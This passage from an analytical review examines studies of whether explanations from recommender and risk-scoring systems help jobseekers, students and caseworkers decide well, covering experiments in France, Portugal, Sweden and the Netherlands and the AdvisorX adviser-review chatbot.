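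Most of these problems would make a real benefit harder to detect, so the result does not show that correct explanations are useless. It is better evidence that people can find an explanation sensible when its weights are wrong, and give it nearly the same ratings as a correct one. An employment service that asked its clients to rate its explanations would probably not discover that the weights were wrong.

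### Should an explanation make people stop and think?

Schellingerhout and colleagues tried to understand the wrong choices by looking at the reasons people gave when they switched. In the real explanations, one path through the graph could have more than 90% of the weight, and the software drew it as a thick line. One participant saw thicker lines leading to the wrong candidate and concluded that this connection was much stronger. The random weights were all roughly equal, so they didn't steer people toward any particular choice, and people relied on what they knew.

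The researchers conclude that the real explanations caused more "healthy friction". An explanation with a clear emphasis will sometimes contradict a person's first impression and make them think again. When an explanation stresses nothing, almost everyone can find support in it for what they already believed. The researchers recommend that designers help people weigh a recommendation instead of trying to convince them it is correct. A system could list the most promising options with the strongest arguments for and against each. It could also highlight the parts of a CV or vacancy that the model used, mark which requirements are firm, and let people choose what to take into account.

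This is good advice, but the experiment gives it little support. Friction is healthy when it makes someone reconsider a bad choice. Here the more decisive explanations seem, if anything, to have drawn people away from the right answer. The model behind them scored only 0.606 for ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, so an accurate explanation of its reasoning would sometimes be a strong argument for a poor match. Because attention weights have no sign, a thick line might even have represented a drawback.

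That last problem is the best reason to adopt the researchers' proposal, which resembles Miller's, because a list of arguments for and against would at least show which way each one counted.

Participants called the explanations a push in the right direction and wanted to check further before deciding. They asked for direct references to the documents, for example that a vacancy requires two years of experience and the candidate has it. This mattered most for requirements that could rule someone out. Participants were puzzled to read that a candidate with similar skills had once held the job, and this made them trust the system less. Schellingerhout and colleagues had expected everyone to want an explanation of why one option ranked above another, but found no general demand for it. Some people already had more information on the screen than they could take in.

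Letting people change the recommendations is another way to make them think. The Labor Market Explorer, a Flemish tool, let jobseekers explore and adjust what the system recommended. If Ana could tell the software that she will not work nights and see the care course fall to ninth place, she would learn how much the ranking depends on that answer and get a more useful list. But she might keep adjusting the settings until the list showed what she already wanted. A test of such a tool would have to measure whether people discovered options they had not considered or only confirmed a preference they already had.

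Schellingerhout and colleagues expect interactive explanations to suit their purpose, although these take longer to learn. They would like to see whether people's choices improve with practice. They also plan to let candidates use their own CVs and to compare real explanations with ones that differ more obviously. Their 2025 paper on OKRA did not include such a test.

### Do explanations make unfamiliar courses more appealing?

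*Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (Chau, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which students could judge the options for themselves. The researchers gave 53 undergraduates five recommendations each, based on the courses they had already taken. The five always came from different departments, because the aim was to interest students in courses they would otherwise overlook. A random 28 of the students also saw an explanation listing up to seven skills from the course that they had already covered and up to seven that would be new to them. Ana, for example, might see that she already knows record-keeping and would learn dementia care.

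Students' average interest in the courses was almost the same with explanations (2.78 out of 5) as without them (2.80). Both groups found the recommendations equally surprising. A smaller study by the same research group, with 46 participants, had suggested that showing students what they already knew raised their ratings, but the new experiment did not replicate that result.

The analysis by Chau and colleagues does not support their claim that explanations significantly increased interest in highly unexpected courses. For courses that surprised students, interest was 0.22 points higher with explanations (p = 0.304). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance in about three experiments out of ten. For courses that did not surprise them, interest was 0.23 points lower with explanations, which could also be due to chance.

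It would be good news if a larger study confirmed this pattern, because an explanation should put people off courses that don't suit them as well as attract them to courses that do. The two effects could cancel out in an average, so researchers would need to know which courses suited which students. They could look at who enrolled and ask those students at the end of term whether they were glad they had. Chau and colleagues agree that enrolment would be better evidence than a questionnaire, although timetable clashes and full classes also affect what students take.

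The only significant effect was among the 15 students who had not yet chosen a major. With explanations, 16.3% of their answers were "neutral", compared with 36.7% without. Chau and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater confidence. Judging by the number of answers reported, they appear to have compared six students with nine. They also combined the neutral answers to three questions, including whether the student had ever heard of the course. For the question about interest alone, the difference was not quite significant.

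Explanations plausibly matter most to people who, like Ana, have not settled on a direction, but six students are too few to establish this. A person can also hold a definite opinion for bad reasons. The students with explanations might have been better informed, or the list of familiar skills might just have given them something to agree with.

The explanations also did not reflect how the recommender chose courses. The recommender was trained on the order in which earlier students had taken their courses, along with details such as their majors. A separate program then extracted skills from the course descriptions and compared them with those of the student's past courses. An explanation such as "You have already covered probability" could therefore be true and helpful even though the recommender had not used it. The program also missed more than a third of the skills that the researchers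 had marked by hand in 50 descriptions, so a course could teach a skill that was missing from the list.

Students gave an average of 3.46 out of 5 when asked whether the explanation helped them decide how interested they were in the course. They were neutral, at 3.04, about whether it helped them see how the course related to their field. Chau and colleagues report these averages for 265 ratings, but the students who saw explanations rated only 140 recommendations, so it is unclear whose answers the averages include.

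### Clear explanations and trusted systems

People may rate a career recommender highly for transparency yet be less sure that they would use it. *XCRS* (Horasanlı, Aydemir and Yilmaz, 2025) describes a system that recommends careers in information technology and online courses that lead to them. Users list what they have studied, mark each item as enjoyed, neutral or not enjoyed, and can add topics they are curious about. A language model then writes a short explanation of each recommended role. The 25 students and professionals who tried the system gave it 4.48 out of 5 for transparency, its highest score. Its lowest score, 3.48, was for how likely they were to use it to plan their careers.

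The transparency question was about how easy the explanations were to understand, not whether people understood how the system had chosen. Someone can find an explanation easy to understand and still know little about how the system chose. For each topic in a role, the system adds 1 if the user is curious about it, 0.75 if they enjoyed it and 0.5 if they were neutral, and subtracts 0.25 if they did not enjoy it. It then divides the total by the number of topics in the role. Horasanlı and colleagues chose these values partly by trial and error.

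Suppose someone has studied three topics that belong to a role, disliked all of them, and is curious about a fourth. Their score for the role is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The cut-off for recommending a role corresponds to a score of about zero, so the system could recommend this one if few others scored higher. The person might find an explanation about their willingness to learn perfectly clear and never discover that one new interest counted for more than three bad experiences.

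Nobody in the study used the system without explanations, so the ratings don't measure what the explanations added. The participants also came from computing, the field the system covers. Someone moving into computing from warehouse work would probably find the same text harder to follow.

In *Transparency and Trustworthiness in User Intentions to Follow Career Recommendations* (2023), Gedrimiene, Celik and colleagues surveyed 106 people in Finland who had used a tool that recommends study programmes and institutions. The users rated the tool as trustworthy but not transparent. Their intention to follow its recommendations depended more on how accurate they thought the recommendations were than on whether they understood where they came from. Gedrimiene and colleagues therefore suggest that developers of such tools emphasise accuracy.

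That conclusion appeals to anyone who thinks people need good advice more than they need reasons. But the survey found a correlation, and there are several ways to produce one. Imagine that 100 people all receive a recommendation to study nursing, and that half of them already wanted to be nurses:

| | Already wanted to be nurses (50) | Did not (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Call the recommendation accurate | 40 | 10 |
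| Intend to follow it | 40 | 10 |

Suppose people's opinion of the recommendation's accuracy has no effect on what they do. In the first group, 80% intend to follow the recommendation whether or not they call it accurate, and in the second group 20% do. Across all 100 people, 34 of the 50 who call it accurate intend to follow it, compared with 16 of the 50 who don't call it accurate. Perceived accuracy looks like a strong predictor because both answers depend on whether people already wanted to be a nurse, but changing someone's mind about accuracy would not change their plans.

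People could also decide to follow a recommendation first and then call it accurate to justify themselves. People who have not yet started a course can hardly know how accurate the recommendation was. They can judge only whether it sounds like them, as the jobseekers in Bhattacharya and Verbert's study did.

Comparing the two predictors could also understate how much explanations matter. If nearly everyone finds a tool opaque, their answers about how well they understand it will hardly vary, so those answers cannot predict much. A good explanation might still have changed many of their minds. To test this, researchers would have to give half the users an explanation and compare the two groups' choices.

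The survey shows that people can trust a tool and intend to follow it without finding it transparent. This should concern employment services as well as reassure them, because their clients may not ask for reasons even when they need them. A 2024 blog post from the Society for Learning Analytics Research (SoLAR), *Big educational decision coming?*, is based on a companion study. It warns that users may trust such guidance or even rely on it too much, and holds developers and guidance practitioners responsible for taking this into account. Gedrimiene and colleagues also found that age affected how transparent people thought the tool was, so a single explanation may not suit everyone.

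### What French jobseekers did with their recommendations

The French field experiments by Bied and colleagues are valuable because they measured what people did, which their intentions predict poorly. In March 2022, 102,314 randomly chosen jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region received an email with a link to a list of recommended vacancies, and another 150,000 did in June 2023. About one in five agreed to take part and looked at the list (18,947 people in the first experiment and 30,973 in the second). The researchers recorded their clicks, applications and hires.

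The first experiment randomly varied which of five algorithms produced the list and whether the jobseeker saw additional information with it. This allows comparisons between the algorithms and between the two displays, but it cannot show whether recommendations are better than none, because every participant got them.

Bied and colleagues emphasise their findings about the algorithms. Jobseekers responded better to lists that combined their stated preferences with their chances of being hired than to lists based on only one of the two. In the second experiment, the newer algorithms, which also learned from past applications, received considerably more clicks and applications than the older ones.

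Extra information is not necessarily an explanation. The researchers' list of outcomes also leaves out what people believed about the vacancies, which would have helped to distinguish informing people from persuading them.

Even so, the experiments show how much a user could learn from an honest explanation. One of the original algorithms matched vacancies to the criteria people had given the employment service, and the other predicted whether they would be hired. On average, the hiring algorithm's top vacancy ranked 2,027th on the preference list, and the preference algorithm's top vacancy ranked 4,403rd on the hiring list. "Recommended for you" could accurately describe either, so a user couldn't tell from that label whether a vacancy resembled what they had asked for or was one where an employer might hire them.

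The preference-based score would be easy to explain because it is a weighted sum. Occupation and skills each count for about 33%, distance for 10%, the lowest acceptable wage for 6.6% and working hours for only 3.3%. A full-time vacancy could therefore rank near the top of the list for a parent who can only work part-time. If the parent could see the weights, they would understand why the list was unhelpful and what needed to change.

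The hiring algorithm is a neural network, which is much harder to explain, but its output can be turned into something people understand. Bied and colleagues estimated that the typical vacancy on the preference list offered a 2% chance that an application would succeed, compared with 6% on the hiring list. Their model of job search gives an idea of what might happen if jobseekers saw such figures. In it, the lowest utility that makes a job worth applying for includes the term

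(k + R) / p

where k is the cost of applying, R is the cost of being rejected (both adjusted for time) and p is the chance of success. Suppose k + R is 0.02, and someone believes that their chance is 6%. The term is then 0.33. If the software tells them that the chance is really 2%, the term rises to 1, so the job has to be better by 0.67 to be worth the trouble. Someone whose surplus was 0.5 before now has a surplus of −0.17. With σ, the measure of how much personal taste varies, set to 1, the probability that they apply falls from 62% to 46%. (Apart from the two chances of success, these figures are invented.)

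An experiment that measured success by the number of applications would count this explanation as a failure, even though it saved some people from a hopeless application. The model assumes that jobseekers know their chances. In the French data, people were less likely to apply when their estimated chance was low, which suggests that they have at least a rough idea of it. To find out whether showing them a figure would improve that idea, researchers would need a separate experiment in which they asked people what they believed before and after seeing it.

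### Choices outside work and education

None of these studies involved a patient choosing a treatment, someone investing their savings or someone looking for a partner. Schellingerhout and colleagues expect similar results in medicine and finance, but they did not test this and note that people's needs can differ greatly between fields. Their prediction concerns experts who know little about AI. A doctor or financial adviser may well behave like the recruiters, picking facts out of an explanation and trusting their own experience over the model's weights.

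A patient has much less experience to draw on. If someone with early cancer read in an explanation that their age was the main reason for recommending surgery, they could hardly object that age should count for less. They might follow the explanation more closely than the recruiters did, so a wrong one could do more harm. But they know better than any doctor how much pain or risk they will accept, just as Ana knows how she feels about nights.

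Schellingerhout and colleagues mention two studies in these fields. One interviewed 48 patients about the use of AI in skin cancer screening. The other, whose title begins "Not transparent and incomprehensible", asked 24 users of an AI-based financial adviser to think aloud while using it and then interviewed them. Interviews like these can show what people find confusing, but not how much an explanation changes their decisions.

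## How do explanations affect counsellors' judgements?

A prediction about a jobseeker can be checked against what happens, unlike the choice of a course. If Ana's caseworker rates her at high risk of long-term unemployment, the employment service will know about a year later whether he was right. Researchers can therefore test whether explanations improve counsellors' judgement of real cases, and one team did so in Portugal.

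### The experiment in Portuguese job centres

Portugal's national employment agency rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. In *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) explain that counsellors then decide who gets retraining, help with a CV or job-search training.

From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors at six job centres used a new model that calculated the rating from 95 features. All of them saw the rating and the risk score behind it. At three centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A high rating came with the six features that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw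 no features. Each counsellor then kept or replaced the rating and stated their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) found that the explanations made counsellors slightly more confident but barely changed the quality of their decisions. Two later papers look for effects that this average could hide. Neither reports the overall share of ratings that counsellors replaced, so they do not show whether explanations made counsellors overrule the model more often.

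### Which ratings did counsellors change?

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, worked out which facts about a jobseeker went with a change to the rating. These are the main ones:

| Counsellors tended to raise the rating if the person | Counsellors tended to lower the rating if the person |
|---|---|
| Was not an EU citizen | Had a college education |
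| Came from a Portuguese-speaking African country | Had been a student |
| Had left school after ninth grade | Was looking for a first job |
| Had no personal employment plan | Had a personal employment plan |
| Did not receive a social integration subsidy | Received a social integration subsidy |
| Had never been long-term unemployed | Had been long-term unemployed before |

The last row looks odd because few counsellors can believe that past unemployment protects people from more of it. The likely reason is that counsellors can only lower a high rating or raise a low one. People who have been long-term unemployed often get a high rating, so any change will lower it, whatever the counsellor believes. The table is therefore an uncertain guide to counsellors' beliefs, which nobody asked them about.

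Wan and colleagues nevertheless treated these facts as signs of what counsellors believed. When counsellors raised a rating, seeing an explanation that contained at least two facts from the left-hand column increased their confidence by 0.27 points more than seeing one that contained none. When they lowered a rating, the equivalent difference for the right-hand column was 0.10 points.

These effects are modest on a five-point scale, but counsellors gained confidence from agreeing with the explanation, without any evidence that the rating was right. Wan and colleagues worry that, of two people with the same high risk, the one whose explanation fits the counsellor's beliefs could get more help. The left-hand column raises another concern, that a counsellor who already thinks foreigners struggle to find work may become surer of it when "not an EU citizen" appears on an official list of reasons.

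### Does a surprising reason distract counsellors?

The second paper, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), examines what happens when an explanation contradicts the counsellor's judgement. It identifies one clear conflict, in which the model associated college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower the risk ratings of college-educated people.

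Wan and colleagues then analysed the 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. Counsellors who saw the explanation were right less often than those who did not, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six features and by 13.9 points when it was. They attribute the additional 10.4-point drop in accuracy to the conflict.

They explain the harm as a problem of attention. Suppose a graduate registers, and the model rates her as high risk and lists her degree among the reasons. The counsellor believes that a degree protects people from unemployment, so this reason stands out. He thinks about whether the model can be right about degrees, pays too little attention to her age or why she left her last job, and gives the degree too much weight. A counsellor who sees only "high risk" has no such reason to distract him.

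The effect was not the same for counsellors who kept the high rating and those who lowered it. Adding up the published estimates gives these differences between counsellors who saw the explanation and counsellors who did not:

| | Right final ratings, percentage points | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| College education not listed, rating kept | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| College education not listed, rating lowered | +2.3 | +0.10 |
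| College education listed, rating kept | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| College education listed, rating lowered | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the damage occurred when counsellors overruled the model about someone whose college education was on the list. They were also slightly less confident in those cases, as they would be if they had noticed the conflict and felt uneasy.

The published estimates also suggest that counsellors' doubts about graduates had some basis. At the centres without explanations, lowered ratings were generally right 43 percentage points less often than kept ones, but only 16 points less often where the explanation would have listed college education. At the centres with explanations, this second gap was about 28 points. The explanation may therefore have harmed a judgement that counsellors made comparatively well without it. Wan and colleagues accept that a conflict could also improve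 decisions if counsellors know something that the model does not, and that an employment service cannot tell in advance whether it will help or harm.

The figures for lowered ratings need careful interpretation because the explanation may have affected which ratings counsellors chose to lower. If it led them to lower ratings only in difficult cases, their lowered ratings would be right less often even if their judgement was as good as before.

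The results also fit other accounts. A counsellor who reads that a degree raises the risk of unemployment might decide that the whole model is nonsense and rely on instinct instead, without paying any special attention to the degree. Nobody recorded what counsellors looked at or thought about. A simple test would be to show some counsellors the same explanation without the line about college. If the attention account is right, they should do better.

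### What six job centres can show

Technical limitations prevented the researchers from assigning explanations to individual counsellors, so they assigned them to whole centres. Wan and colleagues argued in 2022 that this was not a problem. Counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, tenure and gender, although they differed in how many candidates they saw each month. The effect on confidence also tended to grow as the explanation matched more of the counsellors' apparent beliefs, a pattern that ordinary differences between centres would not easily produce.

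This is a reasonable defence of the findings on confidence. The findings on accuracy are more vulnerable, because they also depend on what happened to jobseekers in each area. Suppose a large employer of graduates closed near one of the centres without explanations. High ratings for graduates there would prove correct more often, so counsellors who kept those ratings would look more accurate even if explanations had no effect. One centre handled 62% of registrations in the group without explanations during the experiment, so events in a single area could matter a lot. All the jobseekers' first year of unemployment also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed who stayed out of work.

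The small number of centres also limits how certain the result can be. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if explanations had no effect, the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. The published analysis gives a probability below one in 1,000 for the 10.4-point effect, but it appears to treat the 5,728 ratings as independent. The effect may be real, but an employment service should not assume that it would see an effect of the same size. The absence of any overall improvement matters more to a service that hopes explanations will make its counsellors more accurate.

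### Do explanations make officials trust AI more?

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how explanations affected Dutch police officers who used a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust.

Officers who behave like this will reject some bad advice, as human review is meant to do, but they will also reject good advice that surprises them. If Ana's caseworker accepts the ranking only when he would have suggested the same course himself, the software can hardly improve his advice. The explanation would be most useful when he disagrees, and the Dutch result suggests it may not change his mind. However, police officers work in a very different setting from counsellors, and an experiment that finds no effect cannot rule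 out a small one.

Child welfare workers also seem to judge a score by whether it fits what they already think. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about whether to intervene in a family. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in between. When a score contradicted their decision, they rarely changed the decision. They said instead that the algorithm relied too heavily on old data or particular risk factors and lacked context. These objections can be valid, but a caseworker can raise them in almost any case, whether or not the score is correct.

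### Do caseworkers improve on the algorithm?

Overruling a recommendation is only useful if the caseworker's alternative is better. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service made about people who became unemployed in 2022. An algorithm used 26 facts about each person to predict whether they would soon find work on their own. It recommended either searching independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation without a score or reasons, and they overruled it in 13.5% of cases.

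There is a good argument for letting them do so, even if the algorithm predicts perfectly. In Rambjer's model, the value of giving someone a place on a programme is

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ

Here y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, γ is how much the programme would raise that chance, and α is the weight the service gives to need relative to benefit. Suppose Ana has a 40% chance without the programme, which would add 2 points, while a younger jobseeker has a 60% chance and would gain 15 points. If α is 0.5, a place is worth 0.31 for Ana and 0.28 for him. If α is 0.2, it is worth 0.14 for her and 0.20 for him. The algorithm estimates only y₀, so it would put Ana first whatever the value of α. A caseworker who could tell who would benefit from the programme might choose better.

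On average, the Swedish caseworkers did worse than the algorithm. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who had seen similar people. She first looked at the jobseekers left to search independently, who should mostly find work if caseworkers give the programmes to those who need them most. Their employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than she estimates it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share of people to search independently. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure. Her results table shows that caseworkers were 0.5 points better than random assignment, although a sentence in the text says they were worse.

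Departing from the algorithm at the average rate, rather than always following it, reduced the share of people in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. Earnings were around 3% lower. The effect on employment after 12 months was smaller and could be due to chance. Rambjer could not follow people for long enough to see whether the longer programmes improved employment or earnings later, and a course like Ana's might well take more than a year to do so.

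The algorithm relied heavily on averages for the person's postcode and was not very accurate. The employment service put its accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification. It also recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a larger gap than the difference in their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by sending more natives to programmes (12.7%) and slightly fewer immigrants (15.3%). Their departures from the algorithm's recommendations reduced employment among natives and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

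Some departures had much better grounds than others. When the algorithm recommended help with job search and the caseworker left the person to search alone, the caseworker had to record why. Rambjer compared how many of these people found full-time work within six months with the 55.6% she would expect from a random group of jobseekers:

| Recorded reason | Number of cases | Difference from 55.6%, percentage points |
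|---|---|---|
| Already had some work, or a job starting soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Had a high chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Was getting help from another organisation | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sat on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Caseworkers did well when they knew about a job that the algorithm had not taken into account, and they were somewhat able to recognise people who would manage alone. People who declined the programme rarely found work quickly, but that doesn't prove the caseworker should have insisted, since the programme might not have helped them. Employment is only one measure of good advice. If Ana turns down the care course because she will not work nights, and then takes longer to find a job, her caseworker may still have been right to respect her decision.

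In April 2023 the Swedish service began showing caseworkers the most important features behind each prediction. At the same time, it introduced a more accurate algorithm and gave caseworkers more freedom to overrule it, so comparing decisions before and after that date could not show whether the explanations improved them.

### Checking a draft against its sources

*AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for university students that sends every answer to an academic adviser before the student sees it. The adviser sees a draft, a one-line summary and a list of sources with page numbers or links. If information is missing, the adviser also gets a note about it that no one else can see. If the draft uses the student's stored record, the adviser can see how recent that record is. The adviser can then edit the draft or send it as it is.

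Eight advisers at an American university tried it on four prepared questions. They judged each draft's accuracy and tone, and said how willing they would be to let the system handle such a question:

| What the answer required | Average willingness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| A fact stated directly in a university document | 4.12 |
| Information that no source contained | 3.88 |
| The student's own record | 3.62 |
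| Combining sources for a student who might fail a course | 2.88 |

Four of the eight said that using AdvisorX had eased their earlier concerns, partly because it cited its sources clearly and flagged uncertainty. But they disliked uncertainty in the answer itself. Some rated a draft as incorrect because it used words like "may", even though the separate note explained what was missing. When no source contained the answer, they wanted the system to report that and add nothing more.

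Most advisers thought the draft for the struggling student was accurate but still wanted to reply themselves. One wanted to know what had gone wrong during the term before explaining any rules. Better citations would not have changed this, because only a conversation with the student could provide that information.

Advisers can check a source more easily than a reason. If a draft says that students can drop a course until the tenth week and links to the rule, the adviser can read the rule. The Portuguese counsellors had no document to consult when "college education" appeared on the list, so they could only compare it with what they already believed. But a source can only support part of the advice. The handbook can show whether a student is allowed to drop the course, but not whether she should. A timetable would show Ana's caseworker that the care course includes night placements, but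 not why the software ranked it first.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether sources help advisers find mistakes, which would require giving advisers drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many they corrected. Some of the academics also knew little about university policy, so their accuracy ratings partly reflect how convincing the drafts seemed. Citations made advisers more comfortable, but a genuine link beside a false statement could have the same effect if nobody opened it.

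### What a counsellor's review can catch

Counsellors are most useful when they know a fact that the software lacks. At the first meeting, Swedish caseworkers could correct a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again. When the algorithm had already assessed someone at registration, running it again changed the recommendation in 5% of cases. Ana's caseworker could add her driving licence or her years of stock-keeping in the same way. He needs to see what is in her record, but not how much each fact affected the recommendation.

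A caseworker also needs time to check recommendations. One adviser who tried AdvisorX said that if every response needed checking, "it didn't help me at all". Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor a reliable system for long periods check it less carefully, so a caseworker who has just approved 40 sensible recommendations may well miss a mistake in the next one. They suggest letting the system answer simple factual questions without review, so that advisers have more time for difficult cases. But if the system gave a wrong deadline in one of those answers, nobody would notice until a student had missed the real one.

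Even with more time, counsellors would not learn which of their past judgements were wrong. The Portuguese counsellors received no feedback on their accuracy, and Wan and colleagues recommend showing them where they and the model had each made mistakes. In Sweden, a jobseeker who books another meeting gets whichever caseworker has that slot, so caseworkers seldom see how their decisions turned out. Without feedback, someone who overestimates how easily graduates find work could keep doing so for an entire career.

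Deference is harder to detect, because a counsellor who considers a rating and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who accepts it without considering it. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public officials who use such tools and found that most combined them with their own judgement and few simply deferred. But officials may not notice their own deference, or may not want to admit it. Rules can also produce deference. The Swedish service strongly advised caseworkers against departing from a recommendation of job search assistance, and they needed a committee's approval to send someone to job search assistance against the algorithm's recommendation.

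Even a caseworker with plenty of time and complete freedom is likely to miss a mistake that he shares with the software. Suppose the software ranks care work first for Ana because most women in its records went into care, and he also thinks care work is natural for a woman who looked after her father. The recommendation will seem right to him, and an explanation that mentions her father will probably make him more confident.
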